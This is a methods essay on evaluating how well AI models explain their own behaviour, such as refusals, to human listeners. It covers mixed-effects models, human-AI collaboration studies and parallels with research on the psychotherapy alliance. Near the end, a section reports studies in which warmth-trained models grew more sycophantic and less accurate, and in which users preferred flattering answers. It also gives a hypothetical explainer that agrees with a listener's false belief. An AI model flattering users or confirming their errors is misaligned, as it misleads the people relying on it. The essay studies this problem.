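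Pooling moves every listener's estimate towards the average, so the estimates vary less than listeners' true abilities do. To measure how much listeners differ, an evaluator should therefore report the model's listener variance, not the spread of the individual estimates.

### Reporting the difference in percentage points

Few readers can judge whether an explainer effect of 0.5 on the log-odds scale is large. Its size in percentage points depends on the starting probability: it raises 50 percent to 62 percent, but 90 percent only to 94 percent.

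The evaluator therefore has to average over listeners and items. A Bayesian analysis produces thousands of sets of values for the terms in the model, all plausible given the data. For each set, the evaluator calculates every listener's probability of answering every item correctly with explainer 1 and with explainer 2, and averages the differences. The mean of these averages is the estimate, and the range containing the middle 95 percent of them is the *credible interval*.

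Calculating the difference only for an average listener on an average item is easier, but usually gives a different answer from averaging over all listeners and items. With a baseline of 70 percent, an effect of 0.5 adds 9 percentage points for the average listener. If listeners and items both have a standard deviation of 1, it adds about 8 points on average across all of them, because many listener-item combinations are near 0 or 100 percent, where the same effect changes the percentage less.

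The evaluator also has to decide which items to average over. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends models of this kind for testing AI systems. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The estimate for the larger population has a wider interval because it includes the uncertainty from sampling the questions, so two systems can differ significantly on the benchmark but not across the population. To make a claim about concepts and items beyond those tested, the evaluator draws new ones from the estimated distributions before averaging.

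### Separate abilities for working alone and with AI

Riedl and Weidmann applied a model of this kind to people working with two language models. They used 11,008 answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The data come from an experiment in *ChatBench*, for which Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recruited online workers and paid them ten cents for each correct answer.

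Each person answered three questions alone, then nine others with a chatbot. The researchers assigned people at random to GPT-4o or to Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. They also chose at random who could use the chatbot immediately and who had to answer each question alone first. No one could paste the question into the chat, so people had to decide what to type.

For person i, question j and model m, the equations are:

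- Alone: log-odds = θᵢ − βⱼ
- With AI: log-odds = κᵢ + κₘ − (βⱼ + γⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the person's ability when working alone, κᵢ is their ability when working with AI, and κₘ is the model's contribution. The question's difficulty for people working alone is βⱼ, and γⱼ is how much that difficulty changes when they have AI help. In an evaluation of explanations, κₘ would be the explainer effect and κᵢ the listener effect. Riedl and Weidmann also give a version with a pairing term, δᵢₘ, but couldn't estimate it because each person used only one model.

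### Gains with two models

Working alone, people answered 55.5 percent of the questions correctly. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. Because the credible intervals for the two gains overlap, they see no clear advantage for either model.

That conclusion is too cautious, because two 95 percent intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference between the two estimates excludes zero. In a separate simulation, Riedl and Weidmann estimate how often people would move from a wrong answer to a right one with AI, minus how often they would move the other way. This net rate is 20 percent for GPT-4o (interval 17.4 to 23) and 12.7 percent for Llama (interval 9.8 to 15.5), and these intervals don't overlap.

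The net rate equals the average gain, so it should match the 24 and 16 points. The mismatch may come from averaging over different people and questions. In a 2025 preprint on the same people, Riedl and Weidmann reported gains of 29 and 23 points. The size of the gain therefore depends noticeably on how they specified the analysis, but GPT-4o led by six to eight points both times.

Riedl and Weidmann also compare this small lead with how the models did alone. GPT-4o answered 71 percent of the questions correctly and Llama 39 percent, so a 32-point gap shrank to about six points once people were involved. But those scores come from a test in which the models had to reply with a single letter. Chang and colleagues also let them answer in their own words, as they would in a chat. Weighting each subject by its number of questions, the published accuracies are:

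| | GPT-4o | Llama | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, one letter | 71% | 39% | 32 |
| Model alone, free text | 87% | 64% | 23 |
| People who used the model immediately | 78% | 69% | 9 |
| People who first answered alone | 78% | 73% | 6 |

The gap still shrinks, but it starts at 23 points. People working with GPT-4o did about nine points worse than GPT-4o alone in free text, though they appear to do better than the model when compared with its one-letter scores. People working with Llama did five to nine points better than Llama alone.

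The same problem affects the finding that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve. Riedl and Weidmann classed a question as unsolvable if the model's one-letter answers were right half the time or less. In high school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 49 percent when it answered with one letter and 85 percent when it answered in free text, so it could probably solve many of the "unsolvable" questions in a conversation. A later analysis in their paper uses the free-text scores. On questions that both the person and the model would probably get wrong alone, pairs did 4.6 points better than the more accurate partner, with an interval from 0.9 to 8.1. This modest gain is much better evidence that a conversation can produce answers that neither side would have reached alone.

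### How much the people differed

The two abilities correlated at 0.34 (interval 0.15 to 0.54), so people who did best alone were only somewhat more likely to do best with AI. A model with two abilities also predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with one.

The exact correlation is less certain. It was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone rather than three. Solo ability accounts for about 12 percent of the variance in ability with AI if the correlation is 0.34, and about 41 percent if it is 0.64. Either way, a pre-test that people take alone would be an incomplete guide to how well they work with a chatbot.

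Riedl and Weidmann found no one among the 667 participants whose estimated gain from AI was credibly negative, but this is only weak evidence that AI made nobody perform worse. Each person gave only three solo answers, so the typical uncertainty about someone's solo ability was 0.91, larger than the reported spread of 0.85 between people. The gains averaged roughly 1 on the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. If they are normally distributed, as the model assumes, perhaps a fifth or more of the people did worse with AI, though we can't tell from the data which ones.

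The variance in ability with AI was 0.58, or a standard deviation of 0.76. Based on the accuracies in the table, GPT-4o was only about 0.3 to 0.5 ahead of Llama on the same scale. Being one standard deviation above average at working with AI therefore made more difference than using GPT-4o instead of Llama.

### Skill at drawing out good answers

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the logs of people's conversations with the model. Only 34 percent of the conversations resembled an ordinary benchmark, in which someone enters the question almost word for word, the model answers it and the person submits that answer.

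They then selected more than 300 conversations in which the person submitted a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right by itself. The model gave the correct answer in only 36 percent of these conversations, no clear answer in 43 percent, and a wrong answer in 21 percent. People had often asked a related but different question, or left out information that the model needed. In most of these conversations, therefore, the person had no correct answer to accept or reject.

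Conversely, people sometimes submitted the correct answer to questions that a model by itself got right less than 10 percent of the time. In nearly half of these conversations, the model supplied that answer, which suggests that the person's wording helped it.

Riedl and Weidmann tried to explain why some people are better at working with AI. They used another language model, GPT-4.1, to rate each person's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what someone else knows and intends. Signs include giving the chatbot the information it needs and noticing when it may be wrong. People with higher ratings did better with AI, and the ratings were more strongly linked to performance with AI than to performance alone (a difference of 0.65, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.26). GPT-4.1 also rated the responses they received as better, whereas solo ability made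 no detectable difference to response quality. When a person showed more theory of mind than usual on a question, the response to that question tended to be better too.

These ratings may partly measure how completely people stated the question. The instructions to GPT-4.1 list "answer this question", without the question itself, as a sign of poor theory of mind, but such a message would get a poor response whatever the person was thinking. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge this problem and reduce it by rating each person's general tendency from messages about other questions. They also adjust for message length and for how far the messages departed from the original question. A habit of writing complete messages could still explain much of the result. The interval for the difference of 0.65 also includes zero under some of the alternative assumptions they tried.

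Another result from the study fits this simpler explanation. Riedl and Weidmann isolated the part of people's skill with AI that their solo ability could not predict. This part helped more on questions the model was good at, as one would expect if it consists largely of getting answers the model can give.

An explainer may reduce the need for listeners to be skilled at asking questions. If Omar asks a vague question about refusals and the explainer asks which requests he has in mind, his weakness as a questioner matters less. Evaluators can look for this effect by estimating a separate listener variance for each explainer. If two explainers have the same average score, the results of the one with the smaller variance depend less on who is asking.

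### Conversation and one-way advice

To check that their method would not find benefits of conversation everywhere, Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed an experiment without conversation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to judge whether reviews of books and beers were positive, or to answer logical-reasoning questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Some worked alone, while others saw an AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation. The explanations did not improve accuracy, because they made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

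The reanalysis covers 65,840 answers from 1,621 people:

| | Books | Beers | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People with AI advice | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Effect of advice when the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Effect of advice when the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

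People with advice beat both people alone and the AI alone on every task. But on all 23 items that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without advice.

Riedl and Weidmann then gave each person two random effects. *Judgement* is the person's general accuracy. *Deference* raises accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong, by the same amount on the log-odds scale. On the beer reviews, the standard deviation was 0.74 for judgement and 0.67 for deference, so people differed nearly as much in how far they followed the AI as in how well they judged.

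Listeners' deference to explainers could produce pairing effects. A trusting listener does well with an explainer that is accurate about itself and badly with one that is often wrong, while a sceptical listener's results vary less. If the evaluator tested only the accurate explainer, the trusting listener's deference would look like general ability.

The reanalysis also shows that treating items as random can change the conclusion. On the LSAT questions, people with advice beat the AI by about four points. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the 20 questions as a sample of those the test might have used, the estimate barely changed, but its interval ran from −2.1 to 9.9, so the advantage may not hold for other questions. On the two review tasks, with 50 items each, the advantage remained above zero.

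Riedl and Weidmann regard the contrast between the two experiments as evidence that back-and-forth conversation does something that fixed advice cannot, but other differences between the experiments weaken that evidence. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, everyone who received advice on those 23 items saw a wrong answer. In the chatbot experiment, a model that failed a question in the one-letter test could still answer it correctly in the chat. The experiments also used different tasks, people and AI systems.

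### What the study leaves open about explainers

The chatbot experiment measured how well people answered questions with the chatbot's help. It did not test how well they could answer without it afterward, or whether they had learned anything about how it behaves. The model's equations can be used for explanations, but the estimated variances may be quite different when listeners take a test alone.

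Because each person worked with only one model, the study can't show whether some people are better suited to GPT-4o and others to Llama. Riedl and Weidmann could test for one kind of compatibility, whether either model especially helped people with high solo ability, and found no sign of it. Other kinds, such as a preference for short answers, would have been included in κᵢ.

They do draw a strong conclusion about a different pairing, between people and questions. They report that working with AI produces no idiosyncratic combinations in which a particular person gains unusually much on a particular question. One piece of evidence is that the answers did not vary more than the statistical model predicted. But this check can barely detect such combinations, because there is only one right-or-wrong answer for each person and question. If half of the combinations had a 90 percent chance of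 success and the other half 50 percent, 70 percent of the answers would be correct, and they would vary just as much as if every combination had a 70 percent chance.

In a second, more informative test, Riedl and Weidmann checked whether some people gain more on hard questions and others on easy ones. They found no such pattern, but by their own calculation they could reliably detect it only if its standard deviation was at least 0.63 on the log-odds scale. That is larger than the difference between GPT-4o and Llama, so they could have missed combinations that matter in practice.

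An evaluation of explainers can measure the outcome of each conversation more precisely because each conversation leads to many answers. At a success rate of 70 percent, a single answer has a noise variance of about 1 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 4.8 on the log-odds scale. Twenty answers reduce this to 0.24. Repeated conversations between the same explainer and listener are still necessary to separate the pairing effect from chance variation between conversations.

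Both models date from 2024, and current ones would answer nearly all of these questions correctly. People would then have few model mistakes to correct, but incomplete questions could still lead to errors. The relative importance of the skills that make up κᵢ has therefore probably changed, even if people still differ in how well they ask questions.

### Analysis errors and their signs

| Error | Sign in the output |
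|---|---|
| Treating one listener's answers as independent | The interval is much narrower than in an analysis with one score per listener |
| Treating concepts as fixed in a general claim | The output lists no concept variance, and the interval keeps shrinking as listeners are added |
| Forcing an effect to be the same for everyone | A variance is exactly zero, or the software warns of a "singular" fit |
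| Reading a coefficient as an overall effect | The coefficient changes when the analyst picks a different reference group |
| Estimating pairing without repeated conversations | The pairing variance changes with the analyst's prior assumptions |
| Correlating gains with starting ability | The correlation is strongly negative, whatever the explainer did |

The first error is the same as ignoring therapists in a comparison of treatments. To avoid it, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), a study of people who classified items with AI help, gives every participant and every item a random effect. If 100 listeners per explainer answer 20 items each and differ by a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, leaving out the listener effect makes the standard error about half what it should be.

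An estimated variance of zero between people can hide real differences among them. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 608 people made 6,178 choices about whether to chat with a partner, and a duration varied from choice to choice. People differed greatly in how strongly they responded to the duration, but when the analysis let them differ only in their general tendency to choose the chat, it estimated the variance between them as zero. The analysis fitted far better once it allowed responses to the duration to differ. An evaluator who finds no variance between listeners should likewise check whether the explainer effect differs from listener to listener before concluding that listeners don't matter.

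People often misread coefficients when a model includes an interaction. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses 14,789 decisions by 1,277 people about whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Its model lets the effect of each type of explanation differ between human-written and AI-written texts. The paper warns that the coefficient for a type of explanation therefore describes its effect on human-written texts only. An evaluator who lets the explainer effect differ between ordinary and misleading requests could similarly misread a coefficient for one kind of request as the effect across both. Averaging the predicted differences between explainers over both kinds of request avoids this mistake.

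A Bayesian analysis may run without a warning even when the design can't separate two effects. Bürkner points out that it always produces an answer if the priors are proper probability distributions, even when the data are not enough to distinguish the parameters. The analyst should therefore repeat the analysis with different priors. If the estimated pairing variance doubles when the prior allows larger values, the estimate comes mainly from the prior.

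The last error can make an explainer seem to help weak listeners most. A gain is the later ability minus the earlier one, so people who start low tend to gain more. If the two abilities were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between starting ability and gain would be −0.71. Riedl and Weidmann report −0.89, but unrelated abilities with the variances they estimate would give about −0.84. Their better evidence that AI narrowed the differences between people is that the variance in ability fell from 1.39 when people worked alone to 0.58 when they worked with AI. They describe this as a 59 percent reduction in spread, though the standard deviation fell by about 35 percent.

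## Whether the relationship or the technique produces the result

A statistical model can show that listeners learn more from one explainer than from another, but not why. The better explainer may choose more informative examples, or it may be easier to work with, so that listeners ask more questions and think harder. Psychotherapy researchers have debated a similar question since 1936, when Saul Rosenzweig observed that different therapies seemed to work about equally well and suggested that they worked through what they had in common.

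### The case for common factors

*Common factors* are features that nearly all therapies share, such as a good working relationship, hope, and an account of the problem that makes sense to the patient. Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019), in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*, regard Bruce Wampold's *contextual model* as the best-developed theory of this kind. In Wampold's model, patient and therapist first form a basic bond, and therapy then helps in three ways:

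- *A real relationship.* The patient has contact with a caring and genuine person.
- *Expectations.* The therapist explains the problem and offers a way of dealing with it, which gives the patient hope.
- *Healthy actions.* The procedures of the therapy lead patients to do things that are good for them, such as repairing a friendship.

Technique has a place in the model because patients need some credible procedure, though many different procedures would work about equally well. Laska and colleagues (2014), who defend the common factors approach, do not want to discard treatments that have succeeded in trials.

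Many comparisons of therapies fit this view. In 16 comparisons for depression, cognitive behavioural therapy did better than supportive therapy by an average of only 0.10 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. When a trial finds that one therapy works better, supporters of common factors point out that the other may have been a weak imitation that no one expected to work. Researchers' preferences may also matter. A review of 29 meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.26 between researchers' preference for a therapy and how well it did.

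### The case for specific techniques

DeRubeis, Brotman and Gibbons (2005) reply in *A Conceptual and Methodological Analysis of the Nonspecifics Argument* that equal results do not imply equal causes. Two types of antidepressant work about equally well but act on different chemical systems in the brain, and hardly anyone concludes that their chemistry is irrelevant. Two therapies could also produce the same result in different ways.

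They also deny that different therapies always produce equal results. They compare asking which therapy is best without naming a disorder to asking whether insulin is better than an antibiotic. They identify four disorders for which one therapy has repeatedly beaten a plausible alternative. For panic disorder, a form of cognitive therapy did better than applied relaxation in three studies. The developer of applied relaxation ran one of them, so a researcher's preference for cognitive therapy is unlikely to explain that result.

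Cuijpers and colleagues add that most trials are too small to establish that two therapies are equal. They estimate that the smallest difference that matters to depressed patients is about 0.24 standard deviations, and that a trial would need 548 patients to detect it. In 46 trials that compared cognitive behavioural therapy with another therapy for depression, the average was 52 patients, which is only enough to detect a difference of 0.79 standard deviations. Meta-analyses have more patients, but few of the trials they combine are high quality. Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that no one has yet shown that any factor, common or specific, causes recovery, which is a fair conclusion given the evidence from these comparisons.

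The case for technique is stronger for explainers than for therapists. *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* quotes Wampold and Zac Imel, who say effective treatment requires "a cogent rationale that is accepted by the client". Even a false rationale can give a patient hope, but a listener who accepts a cogent, false account of when a model refuses will predict its refusals badly.

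DeRubeis and colleagues' point about naming the disorder applies to explainers too. Borderline examples may be the best way to teach which requests a model refuses but a poor way to teach which ones lead it to search the web, so an evaluator who averages results across the two concepts could wrongly conclude that technique makes no difference.

### What alliance is, and how researchers measure it

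In *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, Bordin (1979) extended the idea of an alliance from psychoanalysis to all kinds of therapy. His version consists of agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and a bond between patient and therapist. He expected its strength to depend on how well both people's personalities suit the demands of the particular therapy.

Robert Hatcher and Alex Barends concluded from Bordin's theory that alliance and technique cannot be competing explanations for a result. They wrote, "Technique is an activity, alliance is a way to characterize activity." When an explainer quizzes Dana about refusals, the quiz is the technique, and the alliance is how well the two of them work together on it towards the goal of predicting what the model will do. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the technique or the alliance taught her.

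*Change in Psychotherapy* (Castonguay and Grosse Holtforth, 2005), a reply to DeRubeis and colleagues, calls the choice between technique and relationship a false dichotomy. McAleavey and Castonguay (2015) expect common and unique factors to work together "symbiotically (and sometimes parasitically)". An evaluator can still study technique and relationship separately, because explainers can differ in how collaboratively they give the same quiz, and the quality of the quiz can vary while an explainer collaborates equally well.

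Alliance is also different from liking. *Alliance Theory and Measurement* (Hatcher, 2010) distinguishes a bond that supports the work from general warmth and respect, since people can like each other without being able to work together productively. Some positive feelings may even interfere with the work. A patient who idealises the therapist may do well in cognitive behavioural therapy but struggle in a therapy that explores anger towards the therapist.

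Questionnaires do not always separate the relationship from the technique. The most common one, the Working Alliance Inventory, has 36 items on the bond, goals and tasks, each rated from 1 to 7. But Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, found 39 different measures in the studies they reviewed, and the best-established ones share less than half of their variance.

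Evaluators of explainers should therefore ask about the work itself, for example whether the listener and the model agreed on what the listener needed to find out. Whether the model was pleasant to talk to is a separate question. Below, *rapport* means a listener's rating of how well they and the model worked together.

### Four explanations for one correlation

Flückiger and colleagues combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.28, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.30, so alliance accounts for about 8 percent (0.28²) of the variance in outcomes. In 23 studies of therapy over the internet, the correlation was almost the same.

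DeRubeis and colleagues list four possible sources of differences in alliance, apart from measurement error, and each gives the correlation a different meaning:

- *The therapist.* Some therapists form better alliances, and their patients do better as a result. Clinics could then train therapists in this skill or select for it.
- *The patient.* Some patients form good alliances with anyone and would improve with anyone.
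- *Their interaction.* Certain patients and therapists suit each other, so clinics should try to match them.
- *Earlier improvement.* Patients who already feel better think more highly of their therapist.

There is some evidence for the last possibility, *reverse causation*. In two studies of cognitive therapy, alliance early in treatment did not predict later improvement, but improvement did predict alliance late in treatment. In another study, patients who suddenly improved had not reported an unusually good alliance just before, but their alliance was better in the session afterwards. However, in a study of a different therapy for depression, early alliance predicted later improvement, and early improvement did not predict later alliance. DeRubeis and colleagues suggest that alliance may cause improvement in some therapies but not in others.

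*Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) checked whether other variables could explain the correlation between alliance and outcome. It combined 60 samples, totalling 6,061 participants. Some studies had adjusted for patients' characteristics at intake, some for what happened in therapy, such as how competently the therapist delivered it, and some for both. The correlation stayed between 0.23 and 0.31 with or without these adjustments.

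The intake differences these studies measured are therefore unlikely to produce the correlation. Unmeasured differences, such as a patient's motivation, could still produce it, and the analysis does not separate therapists' contributions to the alliance from patients'.

### Separating the therapist's part from the patient's

Baldwin, Wampold and Imel (2007), in *Untangling the Alliance–Outcome Correlation*, separated the two by splitting each patient's alliance rating:

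rating = overall average + (therapist's average − overall average) + (patient's rating − therapist's average)

The first bracket is the therapist's part, which is the same for all of a therapist's patients. It shows whether therapists with better average alliances also have better average outcomes. The second bracket is the patient's part. It shows whether patients who rate the alliance higher than their therapist's other patients also improve more. A single correlation between alliance and outcome mixes the two parts.

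The data came from 331 patients of 80 therapists at American university counselling centres. Patients rated the alliance before their fourth session, and the outcome was their distress at the last session, on a scale from 0 to 180, adjusted for distress at the start. Each extra point in a therapist's average alliance was associated with 0.33 points less distress, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.49. For differences in alliance among patients of the same therapist, the figure was 0.08 and not statistically significant. Patients whose therapist was one standard deviation above average in alliance finished an estimated 5.8 points less distressed, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

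Therapists had only about four patients each in the data, so their averages were imprecise and partly reflected which patients they happened to see. This imprecision makes the two parts look more alike than they are, so it cannot easily explain why the parts differed. A more serious weakness is that the centres did not assign patients at random. A therapist whose patients were easier to work with could have had both better alliances and better outcomes.

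Baldwin and colleagues also tested for reverse causation by separating the patient's contribution to the alliance from the therapist's. If early improvement produced the alliance, then among patients of the same therapist, those who had improved most should have rated the alliance highest and had the best outcomes. The patient's contribution should then have predicted outcomes about as well as the therapist's, but it did not.

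This argument is indirect, and their own explanation of why the patient's part is weak undermines it. They suggest that some people rate every relationship generously and others harshly. Such habits would obscure the patient's part whether alliance caused improvement or improvement caused alliance.

### Why the studies disagree

Later studies have not settled whether the therapist's part or the patient's part matters. When Marcus and colleagues reanalysed data from the same counselling centres with their one-with-many design, both parts were related to outcome. The Swedish study that used this design, *A relational perspective on the association between working alliance and treatment outcome*, found that only the patient's part was significant among 456 patients of 50 therapists, the opposite of what Baldwin and colleagues concluded. Coyne (2021), in *Therapist-Level Moderation of Within-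 and Between-Therapist Process-Outcome Associations*, counted nine earlier studies that had separated the parts. Three found that both mattered, three that only the therapist's did, and three that only the patient's did.

The estimates conflict less than these conclusions do. The table shows the estimates with 95 percent intervals. The Swedish intervals are calculated from the published test statistics.

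| Study | Therapist's part | Patient's part |
|---|---|---|
| Baldwin and colleagues | −0.33 (−0.49 to −0.17) | −0.08 (−0.18 to 0.02) |
| *A relational perspective* | −0.54 (−1.13 to 0.05) | −0.51 (−0.67 to −0.35) |
| Coyne | 0.62 (0.003 to 1.10) | 0.38 (−0.07 to 0.75) |

The scales differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. Coyne's signs are positive because Coyne measured improvement rather than distress. In the Swedish study, the two parts are almost the same size, and the therapist's part misses significance only because 50 therapists give a much less precise estimate than 456 patients. Coyne studied 212 patients of 42 therapists and found only the therapist's part significant, but the intervals overlap so much that the two parts may well be equal. Of the three studies, only Baldwin and colleagues' shows a clear difference between the two parts.

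Differences between the samples may also contribute. Therapists in the Swedish study had nearly identical outcomes, with a therapist effect of 0.6 percent, so there was little variation between therapists for their average alliances to explain. The Swedish researchers also mention differences in patients, treatments and caseloads. In their data, the patient's part also appeared when therapists rated the alliance, which counts against the common suspicion that it appears only because the same person rates both the alliance and the outcome.

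*Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship* (Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) compared 152 studies that differed in the number of patients per therapist. If each therapist in a study has one patient, every difference in alliance between patients is also a difference between therapists, whereas if a few therapists have many patients each, most differences are between patients of the same therapist. The correlation between alliance and outcome depended on the number of patients per therapist, even after adjustment for who did the rating and how the study was designed. This supports a contribution from therapists, though studies with many patients per therapist may differ from others in ways the adjustment missed.

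The patient's part may also vary by therapist. Coyne found that it was stronger for therapists who rated their own alliance-building skill lower. If something similar holds for explainers, rapport could matter a lot with one model and hardly at all with another, and averaging the two would hide that difference.

### Splitting listeners' ratings

The same calculation works for explainers. Suppose nine people each question one of three explainers, rate the rapport from 1 to 7, and then predict 20 refusals:

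| Explainer | Rapport ratings | Correct predictions | Average rating | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 5 | 11, 13, 12 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 15, 14, 16 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 5, 6, 7 | 16, 15, 17 | 6 | 16 |

Among listeners to the same explainer, each extra point of rapport is associated with 0.5 more correct answers, while between explainers, each extra point of average rapport is associated with 2 more. An analysis that ignored who the explainer was would give 1.25 more correct answers per point, which describes neither relationship. Three listeners rated rapport at 5, but they scored 12 with explainer A, 14 with B and 16 with C.

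Among listeners to the same explainer, a correlation between rapport and learning is weak evidence of the explainer's skill. Curious people may enjoy the conversation more and also learn more. Listeners may also rate the rapport highly because they feel they have understood, so the evaluator should collect the ratings before anyone sees a test score. This prevents the scores from influencing the ratings, but people can still sense during the conversation whether they are following it, and that may affect how they rate the rapport.

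A crossed design can remove the effect of generous and harsh rating habits. Suppose ratings average 5 overall, explainer A averages 4, and Dana's ratings of all the explainers average 6. Her expected rating of A is 4 + 6 − 5 = 5. If she gives A a 6, the extra point comes from that pairing or from chance, not from her habit of giving high ratings.

### Two or three explainers are too few

In the example, the correlation between rapport and teaching across explainers is 0.96, but it is based on only three explainers' averages. If rapport and teaching were unrelated, three explainers would still show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 18 percent of the time. With two explainers, the correlation is always perfect unless they tie on either measure, because a straight line fits any two points.

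Recruiting more listeners makes each explainer's average more precise, but there are still only three averages to compare. Even with perfectly measured averages, an evaluator would need about 29 explainers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Testing ten prompts on each of three models gives 30 model-prompt combinations, but those that share a model probably produce similar results, so they provide less information than 30 separate models would.

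The evaluator also could not separate the effect of rapport from that of anything else that ranks the three explainers in the same order. C might have the best rapport and also the longest answers, or the most accurate picture of its own behaviour. With three explainers, the evaluator can defensibly report only that C's listeners gave higher ratings and predicted better.

### Adjusting for rapport can hide a real effect

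Adding each listener's rapport rating to the statistical model can give a badly wrong comparison of explainers, even when the evaluator has assigned listeners at random. An evaluator might add the ratings to compare explainers "at equal rapport" and credit them only for what they say.

Suppose that explainer 2 raises every listener's score by two answers and rapport by one point. Suppose also that curious listeners give higher ratings and learn more with either explainer, but that rapport itself doesn't affect learning.

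| Listener | Rapport with explainer 1 | Score with explainer 1 | Rapport with explainer 2 | Score with explainer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incurious | 3 | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Average | 4 | 12 | 5 | 14 |
| Curious | 5 | 14 | 6 | 16 |

Among listeners who gave a rating of 4, explainer 1's average listener and explainer 2's incurious listener both score 12. Among those who gave a 5, explainer 1's curious listener and explainer 2's average listener both score 14. Adjusting for the rating therefore makes the difference between the explainers zero, although explainer 2 helps everyone. Random assignment had balanced curiosity between the groups, but matching on rapport unbalanced it. Statisticians call this *collider bias*, because the explainer and the listener's curiosity both affect the rating used for adjustment.

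The bias can also make an explainer look better than it is. If explainer 2 taught no better than explainer 1 but lowered rapport by a point, perhaps by correcting people bluntly, its listeners would be more curious than explainer 1's listeners who gave the same rating. Explainer 2 would then appear two answers better.

If rapport does help people learn, adjusting for it also removes part of the explainer's effect from the estimate. An explainer may add three correct answers to a listener's score, one of them because listeners who feel at ease ask more questions. The adjusted estimate would count only two, but someone choosing an explainer wants to know about all three.

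Baldwin and colleagues discuss a similar problem in tests of reverse causation. Researchers often adjust for early improvement before relating alliance to outcome. But if a good alliance caused the early improvement, the adjustment removes part of the effect they are looking for. Baldwin and colleagues repeat the psychologist Paul Meehl's warning that such controls can "pseudofalsify a good causal theory". For the same reason, adjustments for intake characteristics in the 2020 meta-analysis are easier to interpret than adjustments for events during therapy.

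Evaluators can safely adjust for what they measured before the conversation, such as pre-test scores and how often listeners use chatbots. They should report rapport as a separate result. To learn how much rapport contributes, they need to vary it experimentally. Cuijpers and colleagues describe such a trial, in which some therapists would try to strengthen the alliance and others only to keep it steady, but consider it ethically difficult. With explainers, evaluators can run the same model with a warm prompt and a neutral one, and randomly assign listeners to each.

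### Warmth can reduce accuracy

Warmth may also change what an explainer says. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to give warmer answers. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks that included factual questions and medical advice, and the models more often agreed with users' false beliefs. The tasks did not involve models explaining themselves, and a prompt may change a model less than training does. But the same tendency could matter in Omar's conversation. If he proposes that the model refuses whenever a weapon comes up, an agreeable explainer may confirm it, and he will leave satisfied but predict the model's behavior less accurately.

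Listeners' ratings may not reveal the problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. People who received flattering, agreeable answers became more convinced they were in the right. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more.

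More rapport is not always better, and therapy may offer a parallel. Coyne describes a study of substance use treatment in which patients did best with therapists whose average alliance was moderate, and worse with those whose average was very high or very low.

An evaluator who compares warm and neutral prompts should check each version's claims against how the model behaves. If the warm version makes more false claims, the difference in test scores combines the effects of rapport and errors. Equal scores could then mean that warmth helped people learn but the errors cancelled the benefit.

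## Comparison conditions that isolate what an explanation says

Comparing a warm prompt with a neutral one shows the effect of warmth. To measure what the explainer's information adds, an evaluator needs listeners who don't receive that information, or who receive it without a conversation.

Suppose an evaluator divides 500 people at random into five groups of 100. Everyone takes the same test on predicting a model's refusals, but each group spends the fifteen minutes before it differently:

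| Condition | What people do before the test | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | An unrelated puzzle | 50 |
| Uninformative conversation | Chat with the same friendly model about something else | 54 |
| Static text | Read a page with the facts about refusals | 58 |
| Transcript | Read another listener's conversation about refusals | 61 |
| Live conversation | Question the model about refusals | 66 |

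### Subtracting one average from another

Each subtraction gives the value of whatever one group had and the other lacked, provided that nothing else differed.

- *Live interaction* is worth 66 − 61 = 5 points. For this to hold, readers must get transcripts picked at random, rather than the best ones, and must read them as attentively as live listeners follow their own conversations.
- *Informative content* is worth 66 − 54 = 12 points. The uninformative conversation has to be as long and as friendly as the live one, listeners have to expect as much from it, and it must not mislead them about refusals.
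- *Attention alone* is worth 54 − 50 = 4 points. The chat must give nothing away about refusals, which is harder than it sounds. A model that hesitates over a recipe with raw eggs has already revealed something about its caution.

People who find a transcript dull may also quit before the test, leaving an unusually patient group of readers. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, each difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the value of attention could be zero.

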